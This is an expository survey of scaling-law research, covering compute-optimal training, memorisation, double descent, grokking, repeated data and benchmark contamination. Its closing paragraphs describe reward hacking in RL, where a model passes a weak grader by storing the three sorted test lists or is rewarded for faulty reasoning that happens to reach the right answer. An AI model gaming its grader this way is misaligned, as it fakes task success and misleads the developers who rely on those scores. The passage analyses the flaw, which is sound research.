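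In their model, the data varies a great deal in some directions and very little in others. Gradient descent learns the high-variance directions quickly and the rest slowly. A number $p$ summarises how the target is spread across these directions, and a task is difficult, with $p$ below 1, if much of the target lies in the low-variance ones. For a network of $L$ layers, the loss after a long training time $t$ falls as

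$$t^{-pL/[1+p(L-1)]} \quad \text{if } p < 1, \qquad t^{-p} \quad \text{if } p > 1.$$

With $p = 0.4$, the exponent is 0.40 for one layer, 0.57 for two and 0.73 for four. To halve its loss, a one-layer network must train for 5.7 times as long, and a four-layer network for 2.6 times as long. Depth helps because the weights grow as the network learns the easy directions, and in a deep network larger weights speed up learning in the remaining directions. On easy tasks the weights soon stop growing, so depth doesn't change the exponent.

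Linear networks trained on a task made from benchmark image data behaved as predicted. Nonlinear ReLU networks showed a similar but weaker pattern. Deeper ones reached a lower loss late in training on a difficult task but had no consistent advantage on an easy one. The proof assumes a linear target, unlimited data and infinitely small training steps, and the improved exponent can appear only on very large problems. The proof also concerns training time, so it doesn't show that depth reduces the number of distinct examples a network needs.

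These theories fit real language models even less well. The meaning of a text is not a smooth function of its words, since adding "not" can reverse it. Developers also stop training well before the loss settles and later train with rewards, which none of these theories covers. The theories predict the slope of the scaling curve much better than absolute amounts, and a budget depends on both. A developer planning a large run therefore has to measure the curve by training a series of smaller models.

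## Controlled experiments on how loss falls with data and compute

In a scaling-law experiment, researchers do many small training runs that vary the number of parameters $N$ and the number of tokens $D$. They fit a formula to the resulting losses and use it to predict the loss of a run too expensive to try more than once. If the loss follows a power law, the points lie on a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. In *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, Weng (2026) describes the central question as how to divide compute $C$ between parameters and data. Since $C \approx 6ND$, doubling the model's size on a fixed compute budget means halving the number of tokens.

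### Two answers on model size

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. When only the number of parameters, $N$, limited performance, the loss fell in proportion to $N^{-0.076}$, so doubling the parameters cut it by about 5 per cent. When only the number of tokens, $D$, was limiting, the loss fell in proportion to $D^{-0.095}$. The shape of the network had little effect, even when the ratio of width to depth varied by a factor of 40.

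Larger models also needed fewer tokens to reach a given loss. Kaplan and colleagues therefore advised using most of any extra compute to add parameters, with parameters growing as $N \propto C^{0.73}$ and training tokens as $D \propto C^{0.27}$, where $C$ is compute. With ten times the compute, a model would have 5.4 times the parameters and train on 1.9 times the tokens.

These exponents could not all hold forever. If data grows as $C^{0.27}$, the lowest loss possible with that data falls as $C^{-0.095 \times 0.27}$, or about $C^{-0.026}$. The predicted loss falls faster, as $C^{-0.05}$, so at some compute budget it would drop below the lowest loss possible with the data.

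Developers nonetheless built very large models and trained them on similar amounts of text. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, about one token per parameter. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that this was far too little data. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and analysed the results in three ways:

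1. They trained models of each size for several different lengths of time, and noted which model had the lowest loss at each level of compute.
2. They fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each. Small models had too few parameters and large ones saw too little text, so the loss traced a valley. A parabola fitted to the valley gave the best size.
3. They fitted one formula to all the runs:

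$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

$E$ is the irreducible loss. The second term is the penalty for having only $N$ parameters, which is a form of approximation error. The third is the penalty for training on only $D$ tokens, and it combines statistical and optimisation error.

All three analyses implied that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate, each roughly as the square root of compute. Hoffmann and colleagues then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about as much compute as Gopher's training had used. Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every test. Some of the gain came from other changes, including a better version of gradient descent, but training the larger Gopher had clearly wasted compute.

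### Why the answers differed, and what was wrong with the fit

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the disagreement partly on the learning rate, the size of the training steps, which developers usually reduce gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model and read off losses partway through, when the steps were still large. This made short runs look worse than they would have with a schedule matched to their length. In a direct test at $10^{21}$ FLOP, a 2.8-billion-parameter model finished with a lower loss than a 4.74-billion-parameter model, whose size was close to what Kaplan and colleagues' formula recommends.

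*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes much of the gap to Kaplan and colleagues leaving embeddings, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, out of their parameter counts. This hardly matters in a large model, but one of their small models, with two layers of width 128, had 6.4 million parameters in the embeddings and only about 0.4 million elsewhere. From that model to their 48-layer model of width 1,600, the parameter count grows 3,750-fold without token embeddings but only about 230-fold with them. The best model size therefore seemed to rise much faster with compute than it really did. The paper simulated the Chinchilla study using small models and leaving embeddings out of the count, and got exponents close to Kaplan and colleagues'.

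The Chinchilla study also contained an error. Its published formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter for a model of Chinchilla's size, although its other two analyses gave about 20, and Chinchilla itself was trained on about 20. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered data for 240 of the runs from a published chart by reading the colour of each point, then refitted the formula.

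| Fit | $E$ | $A$ | $\alpha$ | $B$ | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

The new fit gives about 20 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann's team confirmed that their fitting program had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made it stop too early. Rounding added further error, since shortening $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens. The early stop also explains why the original paper gave such a narrow range for the model-size exponent, between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that this precision would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

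The second analysis is also biased, because it fits a parabola to a valley in the loss that is not exactly parabolic. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* that this gives the wrong optimum even on artificial data without noise. For Meta's Llama 3, they estimate that the error corresponds to 6.5 per cent of the training budget, or about 1.4 million dollars. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) warn in their survey *(Mis)Fitting* that the choice of equation, training setup and fitting method can each change a study's conclusions. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that the best model size curved downwards at their largest budgets, so extrapolating in a straight line may still give models that are too big.

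### What ten times the compute buys

For a budget $C$, the formula gives the lowest loss when

$$N = G\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}, \qquad D = \frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}, \qquad G = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{1/(\alpha+\beta)}.$$

With Besiroglu and colleagues' values, $G$ is about 0.12 and the two exponents are 0.513 and 0.487. The table shows results for Gopher's budget and for budgets 10 and 100 times as large.

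| Compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5.76 \times 10^{23}$ | 72 billion | 1.3 trillion | 1.974 | 0.157 |
| $5.76 \times 10^{24}$ | 235 billion | 4.1 trillion | 1.921 | 0.104 |
| $5.76 \times 10^{25}$ | 766 billion | 12.5 trillion | 1.886 | 0.069 |

Each tenfold increase in compute allows about 3.3 times the parameters and 3.1 times the tokens. The first such increase lowers the loss by 0.053, which is under 3 per cent of the total but a third of the part that training can remove. Halving the removable part takes about 49 times the compute. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent implies that halving the whole loss would take a million times the compute, but the whole loss cannot be halved if its floor really is 1.82.

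The estimated floor has a standard error of 0.03, about a fifth of the distance that remained at Gopher's budget, and each loss can be read from the chart's colours only to within about 0.01. Hoffmann and colleagues' unrounded values give a lower floor of 1.69. That leaves more loss to remove, but halving the removable part then takes a larger increase in compute, by a factor of 88.

A slightly wrong split of compute between model size and data raises the loss only slightly at first. If a developer spent the first tenfold increase in compute as Kaplan and colleagues advised, the loss would be 0.002 higher than the best possible. The gap grows if developers follow the wrong rule over many increases. By this fit, a run with a better split could have matched Gopher's loss with half the compute.

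Many developers now depart from the rule on purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget. A smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run, which matters when millions of people use it. Microsoft AI's 2026 technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1*, describes a mixture-of-experts model that uses 34.7 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 30 trillion tokens in its main phase, or about 865 per active parameter. The figure of 20 is not universal either, since Microsoft AI puts the Chinchilla-optimal region for its own designs at 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter.

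The data requirement therefore grows more slowly than the compute budget, but it still grows quickly. Under the corrected fit, 10,000 times the compute requires 89 times the tokens, and a developer who wants a smaller model that costs less to run needs more. These estimates assume fresh text, because the Chinchilla runs used less than one epoch of their data.

### Rare concepts and exponential data

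Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, studied how many examples of a particular thing a model needs. They tested 34 models that link images with text. Ten were CLIP models, which learn to match pictures to captions and can then classify a picture by choosing the label that fits it best. The other 24 generate images from descriptions. Developers call performance on these tasks "zero-shot" because the models get no extra training for the test.

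The tests covered 4,029 concepts, including objects, scenes and activities, from 27 sets of tasks. Udandarao and colleagues counted how often each concept appeared in five training collections, the largest of which held about 400 million captioned images. For their main results, they counted an image only if its caption mentioned the concept and an image-tagging program also found the concept in it.

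Average performance rose linearly with the logarithm of the concept's frequency. If increasing the number of examples from 100 to 1,000 raised accuracy by ten points, the next ten points would require increasing it to 10,000. The pattern held across classification, image retrieval and image generation.

One explanation might be that common concepts have more training images that closely resemble the test images. Udandarao and colleagues tested this with a model trained on 200 million images minus the 50 million most similar to the test images. Performance dropped substantially, but the straight line remained. The line also appeared in models trained on 30 million artificial image–text pairs with a different mix of concepts.

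These controls don't rule out the possibility that rare concepts are harder in themselves, because neither control changed the frequency of one concept while holding everything else fixed. Telling a wormsnake from other small snakes, for example, takes more skill than recognising a dog. The published lines also show averages over groups of concepts, so it is hard to tell from them how reliably frequency predicts performance on any one concept.

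Udandarao and colleagues cite other studies that support the general link between training data and performance. Concurrent work by Parashar and colleagues examined CLIP's weakness with rare concepts, and earlier studies connected language models' question answering and numerical reasoning to the contents of their training text.

The word "exponential" here refers to diminishing returns, and the amount of data needed depends on how a developer obtains the examples. At the ten-point rate above, a developer with 400 million pairs, including 100 pictures of wormsnakes, would need 40 billion pairs to gain 20 points by enlarging the whole collection in proportion. Collecting wormsnake pictures directly would take 9,900 more pictures. Targeted collection is useful only when someone knows in advance which concepts matter, and over two thirds of the concepts in the study's classification tests were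 extremely rare in the training data.

Udandarao and colleagues also built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts. Forty CLIP models scored up to 20 percentage points lower on it than on ImageNet. Among the higher-capacity models, however, each extra point on ImageNet went with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts, so the gap narrowed as models improved. The number of examples a concept needs therefore depends on the model.

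### From loss to task success

Loss and usefulness are only loosely connected, as a comparison of Gopher and Chinchilla shows. On a set of Wikipedia articles, Gopher's perplexity was 7.75 and Chinchilla's was 7.16, so Chinchilla's loss was lower by 0.08, or about 4 per cent. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, Gopher scored 60.0 per cent and Chinchilla 67.6 per cent. Chinchilla still did worse in four subjects, including college mathematics, where it scored 32 per cent and Gopher 37 per cent.

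One reason is that the loss is an average over every token, and most tokens have nothing to do with a given skill. If one token in a thousand depends on getting a calculation right, and the model's probability for those tokens rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the average loss falls by only 0.002, even though the model has gone from usually failing the calculation to usually succeeding. Better guesses at people's surnames could lower the loss by the same amount without changing the model's arithmetic.

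The scoring method can also turn steady progress into a jump. Consider a sum whose answer has ten digits, and a model that gets each digit right independently:

| Digits right | Whole answers right |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |

The share of sums a model gets entirely right stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply, while the share of correct digits rises steadily. The share of correct digits is better for forecasting because it shows progress that the other measure misses. But the jump matters to a customer who needs the whole sum to be right.

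The course notes *CS336 Lecture 9* accordingly describe loss as scaling predictably and performance on particular tasks as much less predictable. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, are more optimistic about task performance. The two positions are compatible if sudden gains on single tasks average into a smooth trend over many tasks, as they did in Michaud and colleagues' experiment with 500 parity problems.

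A model can also have more to learn when its loss is close to its floor, and reducing the loss by the last few hundredths may provide much of what people want from the model. A commenter on the forum post *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* points to experiments in which generative models, after further training as classifiers, kept improving at classification even as their original loss approached its limit.

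### Returns in the reinforcement learning stage

Developers usually track progress in the RL stage by test scores. Microsoft AI's report shows scores rising roughly in line with the logarithm of training over thousands of steps. One run focused on science and mathematics, and the report charts its scores on a school mathematics competition and on hard programming problems. Another focused on software engineering. The model had seen no worked examples of reasoning before this stage, so its progress did not come from copying another model's chains of thought.

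Each equal gain on such a curve requires multiplying the amount of training by the same factor, as on the chart of OpenAI's o1 model in *The Scaling Paradox*. Microsoft AI designed its method to sustain this kind of improvement over long runs. Its charts are good evidence that a well-tuned run can keep improving for thousands of steps, but they come from one developer and don't show how steep the curve would be with other methods.

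A straight middle section on a log-linear chart doesn't show how scores will change near the top. Suppose that the odds of a correct answer double with every fourfold increase in compute. A model that scores 20 per cent with one unit of compute will score 33, 50, 67 and 80 per cent with 4, 16, 64 and 256 units, which looks almost straight on a logarithmic chart. Extending that line would put a score of 99 per cent at about 1,500 units, but the model would need about 157,000. The odds in this example follow an ordinary power law, growing as the square root of compute. A log-linear chart can therefore understate the compute needed for the final points, and it can't establish that compute requirements grow exponentially.

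Tests also measure little further progress once scores approach 100 per cent. After training, MAI-Thinking-1 scored 97.0 per cent on the 2025 edition of the mathematics competition, so it could gain at most 3 points there. It scored 52.8 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, where it could still improve substantially.

### Are the returns poor?

Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote *The Scaling Paradox*, takes these curves as evidence of very poor returns. According to *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, he argues that progress will stall fairly quickly unless the next models speed up AI research or developers find a new way to scale. Ord also argues that letting a model work longer on each question during inference (running a trained model) brings only logarithmic gains, so it is not a cheap way to keep improving results.

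According to the forum post, this is probably right for everyday use, where few people will pay a thousand times more for a slightly better answer. The post suggests a possible exception when an answer must reach some threshold to be useful. A query costing 100,000 dollars might solve an open research problem that a 100-dollar query could not, and the solution could be worth far more than the difference in price. The post expresses uncertainty about how common such cases are. Mathematical proof is a good example, because an almost complete proof does not establish the theorem.

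Another reply is that scaling helps models complete long tasks, as the 2025 forum post *Log-linear Scaling is Worth the Cost due to Gains in Long-Horizon Tasks* argues. Suppose a model gets each step right 98 per cent of the time, errors are independent, and any error makes the task fail. The model can then finish a 34-step task about half the time. With the same success rate, it can finish 69 steps at 99 per cent accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9 per cent. A gain of one percentage point in accuracy per step can therefore double the length of task a model can complete. Real agents sometimes notice and correct their mistakes, so the exact numbers will differ, but small improvements in reliability still compound.

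Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, accepts that returns diminish but treats the compute in a scaling law as an abstract amount of work. Lu argues that the practical burden also depends on how efficiently developers carry out that work. Microsoft AI's comparison of two network designs illustrates the difference. The rejected design was 94 per cent as efficient as the chosen one at reaching the same loss when measured in FLOP, but only 73 per cent as efficient when measured in training time. Efficiency gains of this kind can reduce the resources needed for progress even if the scaling exponent never changes.

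Ord is right that scaling alone buys less and less improvement in loss per unit of compute. His prediction of a wall also assumes that a model's value rises no faster than its score, and the evidence on thresholds and long tasks counts against that assumption. The choice of curve matters too. By the corrected Chinchilla fit, halving the removable loss takes 49 times the compute, which fivefold annual growth would provide in about two and a half years. The next halving would take another 49-fold increase, so the pace depends on whether budgets and efficiency can keep growing at that rate.

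## Experiments on memorisation, overfitting and repeated data

The Chinchilla runs used each piece of text at most once, which gave the models little chance to memorise it. Developers who run short of new text will have to train on the same text more than once. That makes the second worry about scaling more pressing, namely that networks will fit their data without learning the rules behind it.

In the classical account, error on new data follows a U-shaped curve, falling and then rising as a model gains parameters. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) quote a textbook's warning that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly". By this reasoning, a network with more parameters than training examples should do badly on new data.

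### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested how much a network can memorise. They took CIFAR-10, whose training set has 50,000 small photographs in ten categories, and replaced every label with a random one, so that a network could fit the labels only by memorising them. They trained standard image networks on the original and the random labels with the same settings, and did the same with ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs, which fall into 1,000 categories. The table gives results for versions of a network called Inception, trained without the usual measures against overfitting.

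| Training data | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Accuracy of guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, true labels | 100% | 85.75% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, random labels | 100% | 9.78% | 10% |
| ImageNet, true labels | 99.53% | 59.80% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet, random labels | 95.20% | 0.11% | 0.1% |

The network trained on CIFAR-10 had 1.65 million parameters, or 33 per training image. Training it on random labels took longer by only a small constant factor. Networks could also fit labels for images made of random pixels.

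Only the labels differed between the two runs, so the network's capacity cannot explain why it generalised in one and not in the other. The error bound in the opening section cannot explain this either. Its statistical term depends on the worst network of a given type, and some networks of this type fit pure noise, so the bound allows almost any error on new photographs.

Regularisation, meaning techniques that discourage a network from fitting accidental patterns, does not explain the difference either. One such technique, weight decay, shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. Combined with random cropping of the images, it raised test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.75 to 89.05 per cent. On ImageNet, a fuller set of techniques raised accuracy from 59.80 to 77.84 per cent. These gains are useful, but the networks generalised well without these techniques. *Benign interpolation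 and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes that a learning method can generalise well even when the family of functions it chooses from is not simple. The explanation must then involve both the data and which function training selects from the many that fit.

Zhang and colleagues also trained networks with only some of the labels randomised. The networks still fitted every label, and their error on new photographs rose steadily with the share of random labels. Memorising wrong labels therefore makes a network less accurate, but it can still learn from the correct labels when a moderate number are wrong.

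### Double descent

Belkin and colleagues found that the textbook U-shaped error curve is only the first half of a longer one, known as double descent. They trained a simple two-layer network on 10,000 handwritten digits, keeping its first layer random and fitting only the second. With few units, error on new digits followed the U shape. It peaked at 10,000 units, where the network had just enough units to fit every training digit and its predictions on new digits were no better than guessing. As the network grew further, the error fell again and ended below the lowest point of the U.

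At the peak, essentially only one setting of the weights fits all the examples, and it requires extreme values. A larger network has many settings that fit, and training can find one with small weights, which usually gives a smoother function. When Belkin and colleagues fitted curves through ten points, the overall size of the weights was about 695 with 40 units and 159 with 4,000.

For a network that learns all its layers, the peak occurs when the number of parameters roughly equals the number of examples times the number of categories. With 4,000 digits in ten categories, that is 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden units.

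Longer training also lets a network fit more examples. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) therefore measured model complexity by the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit almost perfectly, instead of by the parameter count. Test error tends to peak when that number is close to the size of the training set, so a developer can reach the peak by changing the model, the length of training or the amount of data. In one translation experiment, some transformers had a higher test loss after training on 18,000 examples than after training on 4,000, because they could only just fit the larger set. When a large image network was trained on partly mislabelled photographs, its test error fell, rose and then fell again as training continued.

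Noisy labels made all these peaks higher. With correct labels, CIFAR-10 produced only a plateau, but CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories, still produced a peak. Models generalise worse near a peak, but using a larger model, regularising more strongly or stopping training earlier can often avoid this.

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) shows double descent in a linear model as well as an image network, and traces the idea back to three decades before its recent revival. Double descent has not been much of an obstacle for language models. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), it generally does not appear in their scaling studies, perhaps because early stopping and SGD smooth it away. Another reason is that a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter is far from being able to fit them all.

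### When fitting the noise is harmless

A model can sometimes fit noisy data exactly and still predict new data almost as well as possible, which theorists call benign overfitting. The clearest results concern linear regression, where the prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs. With more weights than examples, infinitely many settings usually fit the data exactly. If gradient descent starts with all weights at zero, it finds the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. This is because each step adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, so the weights are always a linear combination of those inputs.

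Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when this smallest fit predicts well. Suppose the inputs vary along perpendicular directions, strongly in $k$ of them and weakly in the rest, and call the variances in the weak directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$ With $n$ examples and label noise of variance $\sigma^2$, fitting the noise adds to the error on new data, up to a constant factor,

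$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k}{n} + \frac{n}{R_k}\right), \qquad R_k = \frac{(v_1 + v_2 + \dots)^2}{v_1^2 + v_2^2 + \dots}.$$

$R_k$ is an effective count of the weak directions, and equals their actual number if they all have the same variance. With 10,000 examples, 100 strong directions and a million equally weak ones, the bracket is 0.01 + 0.01, so fitting the noise adds little to the test error. With only 20,000 weak directions, the second term is 0.5, and fitting the noise adds a substantial fraction of $\sigma^2$.

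Benign overfitting thus requires far more weak directions than examples, so that the fit can spread the noise thinly across the weak directions. The total variance divided by the variance in the strongest direction must also be small compared with $n$, or the fit may lose the real signal.

The formula assumes that new data come from the same source as the training data. The noise remains in the weights, but it lies in directions along which inputs from that source barely vary. If inputs from another source vary 100 times as much in those directions, that part of the error grows 100-fold, so overfitting that is harmless on data from the training source can be harmful on data from elsewhere.

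It is unclear how far this theory applies to deep networks. Bartlett and colleagues point out that their assumptions fail even for very wide networks that behave almost linearly. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that if training favours weights that are small by a different measure, the outcome can depend on whether the data follow a Gaussian distribution. The size of the weights alone is also an unreliable guide to test error. When Zhang and colleagues preprocessed images of digits before fitting a model of this kind, the overall size of its weights rose from about 220 to 390, while its test error halved from 1.2 to 0.6 per cent.

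### Grokking

In modular addition, numbers wrap around as the hours do on a clock. With a modulus of 97, 96 + 3 gives 2. There are 9,409 possible sums, and *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) uses 1,882 of them for training and the other 7,527 for testing. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 4 comes after 3. It first memorises the training sums and fails on the test sums. Much later, with no change in the data, it starts to get the test sums right too. In *Exploring Grokking* (2024), a transformer took around 6,000 epochs to generalise on this task.

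Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named the phenomenon in *Grokking*. Their most striking example was division modulo 97, with half of the cases in the training set. Training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely improved for 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to catch up.

The delay depends strongly on how much data the network has. On a related task, combining permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues varied the share of cases used for training. When that share was around 25 to 30 per cent, removing one percentage point of the data raised the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. At that rate, removing five points would multiply it by five to eight. Extra computation can make up for missing data here, but the training time needed grows exponentially as data becomes scarcer, even though the problem stays the same size.

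Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, offer a theoretical explanation of grokking in modular addition. Early in training, a network behaves roughly like a model with fixed features. They proved that such a model, if it treats the number symbols alike, cannot do well on new sums unless it has seen a constant fraction of all possible sums. Later the network changes its features, and solutions with small weights can then generalise from substantially fewer examples. Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis*, estimated how well a short description could reproduce a network's weights. Their results are consistent with this account. The weights became simpler as networks learned and more complex during overfitting, and in grokking the change followed the delayed improvement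 on new data.

Grokking shows that further training can help even when the test score is flat, but it does not justify training every model a thousand times longer. Power and colleagues found that with more data, accuracy on the training and test cases rose nearly together. On a more complicated formula, the network never generalised within the training budget, even when trained on 95 per cent of the cases. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved that grokking can occur in a form of linear regression, and that tuning the training settings can lengthen the delay or remove it. They conclude that grokking results from particular training conditions and does not call for a new kind of network.

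Longer training can also reduce test accuracy. In the ImageNet run with true labels and no regularisation, it reached 63.16 per cent and then fell to 59.80 per cent. A developer can save copies of a model during training and keep the one that does best on held-out data. This gives the benefit of stopping early, but it does not show whether the model would improve later with more training.

Something similar may happen in language models. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) tested models on five points of grammar, using pairs of sentences in which one was correct and the other was not. They separated the pairs by whether their key phrase had appeared in a stretch of the training text. The models succeeded first on the pairs whose phrase had appeared, and on the others only after a delay.

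### How often a model can reread its text

Most large language models before 2023 trained for a single epoch. Each passage is new to the model during the first epoch, so its training loss is nearly the same as its held-out loss and it hardly overfits. Overfitting becomes more likely when developers reuse data.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured the effect of repeating data in more than 400 training runs, using models of up to 8.7 billion parameters and training for up to 1,500 epochs. The largest model, trained for four epochs on 44 billion distinct tokens, had a held-out loss only 0.5 per cent higher than the same model trained for one epoch on 178 billion.

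They fitted a formula for the amount of fresh text that repeated text is worth. If $U$ is the number of distinct tokens and $R$ the number of passes after the first, then

$$D' \approx U + 15U\left(1 - e^{-R/15}\right).$$

| Epochs | Equivalent fresh text, as a multiple of $U$ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 14.9 |
| Unlimited | 16 |

Four epochs are thus almost as good as four times the data, but 40 epochs are worth less than 15 times the data. The formula overestimates the value of heavy repetition because it assumes that an extra pass never does harm. In some runs, including some with 44 epochs, held-out loss started to rise partway through training. The held-out text came from the same source as the training data, so this rise means that the model's generalisation got worse.

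A developer with little text but plenty of compute can still improve a model substantially. With only 100 million distinct tokens, Muennighoff and colleagues got the best results by using 20 to 60 times as many parameters and epochs as the one-epoch optimum, which cut the loss by more than half but used about 7,000 times as much compute. They also found that adding Python code to English text could double the effective amount of data, even for tasks in ordinary language.

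### Ample compute and fixed data

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied how well a model can do on a fixed amount of text with unlimited compute. They used only 200 million tokens so that they would have enough compute for extreme overtraining. With the usual training settings, adding either epochs or parameters eventually raised held-out loss. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after they tuned the number of epochs for each.

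Stronger regularisation removed that problem. The best weight decay for the largest models was about 30 times the usual value, and with this change the loss fell steadily as models grew. Extrapolating this trend gives a loss of 3.43 for an infinitely large model.

Training several models and averaging their predictions worked better still. The models start from different random weights and see the data in a different order, so they may learn different features of the text. Averaging three models of 300 million parameters gave a lower loss than the extrapolated limit for a single model of any size. For an unlimited number of such models, the extrapolated loss was 3.34. It fell to 3.27 when each model trained for more epochs with less weight decay, even though these settings made the individual models overfit more.

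Kim and colleagues estimate that combining all these methods would match the usual settings with 5.17 times less data. This figure compares extrapolated limits rather than trained models. The practical results are more modest but easier to trust. One model of 300 million parameters, trained to imitate a group of eight, kept 83 per cent of the group's benefit and took an eighth of the computation to run. When training continued on mathematics, a group of models that repeated 4 billion tokens outperformed a single model trained in the default way on the full 73 billion.

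Diffusion language models may also make better use of repeated text. Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they predict each token from those before it. A diffusion model instead learns to restore text with randomly chosen tokens missing or corrupted. Each pass can hide different tokens, so the model trains on new predictions from the same passage. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) compares the two kinds using Muennighoff and colleagues' formula and finds that diffusion works better when data is scarce but compute is plentiful.

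### Filtering against repetition

Developers usually filter web text heavily, which improves its average quality but leaves less of it. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han argue that heavy filtering is a mistake for large models. A developer who filters aggressively must repeat the remaining text for dozens of epochs, which they say gives worse results than training on a larger dataset of lower average quality.

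In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1 per cent of the text. They then trained models of up to a billion parameters on each version for many epochs. The filtered text was better for small models or short training, but for models of 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered text eventually beat all five filtered versions.

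Large models also tolerated worse data. Mohri and colleagues added web pages with each page's words shuffled. With enough training, a 330-million-parameter model did better with most of these mixtures than without them, even though the shuffled pages kept little more than which words occur together. A large model can apparently learn to treat such text separately, but it cannot do this for false statements that look like good text. Enough copies of "The capital of France is Copenhagen" would teach it the wrong answer. However, in a brief check of web pages on four academic subjects, pages that supported the correct answer were at least ten times as common as pages that contradicted it.

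This result is not yet a reason to stop filtering data for the largest training runs. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their version of Common Crawl would beat training on data selected by one standard filter at around $10^{30}$ FLOP. That is about 2,000 times their figure for the largest current pretraining runs, and they extrapolate from samples of at most 10 billion tokens. They expect filtering to remain important wherever compute is the bottleneck.

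*Repetition over Diversity* (2026) also found, at ordinary budgets, that several epochs on a small, carefully filtered German collection consistently beat one pass over a larger and less filtered one, with gains continuing after seven epochs. This is compatible with the finding of Mohri and colleagues, because they allowed the unfiltered text many epochs as well. Repeating good text a few times is a sound choice for a limited budget. The case against filtering applies when filtering would make a large model repeat a small collection dozens of times.

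### Overfitting that held-out loss can miss

A model may have seen a benchmark's questions and answers during training, which researchers call contamination. Suppose a model can answer 60 per cent of new questions of some kind, and its training text contained a fifth of the benchmark. If it memorised those answers, it will score

$$0.2 \times 100\% + 0.8 \times 60\% = 68\%.$$

Held-out loss would not reveal benchmark contamination, because benchmark questions make up a tiny share of any large text sample, and copies of them may also be in the held-out sample. Mohri and colleagues did not expect contamination in their experiments, since their training sets held at most 10 billion tokens, but a developer who trains on much of the public web cannot assume the same. Better tests use questions written after the training data was collected, or reworded questions that keep the difficulty but change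 the answer.

The RL stage brings a different risk because, when a program marks the answers, training rewards whatever that program accepts. If the marking program tests a sorting program on only three lists, a model can earn full marks by writing one that just stores the three sorted lists. If it checks only the final answer to a calculation, training also rewards faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, as in the parity problems where wrong chains of thought do so half the time.

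More practice problems do not correct for a flaw in the grader, because the flaw rewards the same mistake every time, whereas random labelling errors tend to cancel out over many examples. Held-out problems do not reveal the flaw either if the same grader marks them, nor does the loss on ordinary text, which measures a different skill.

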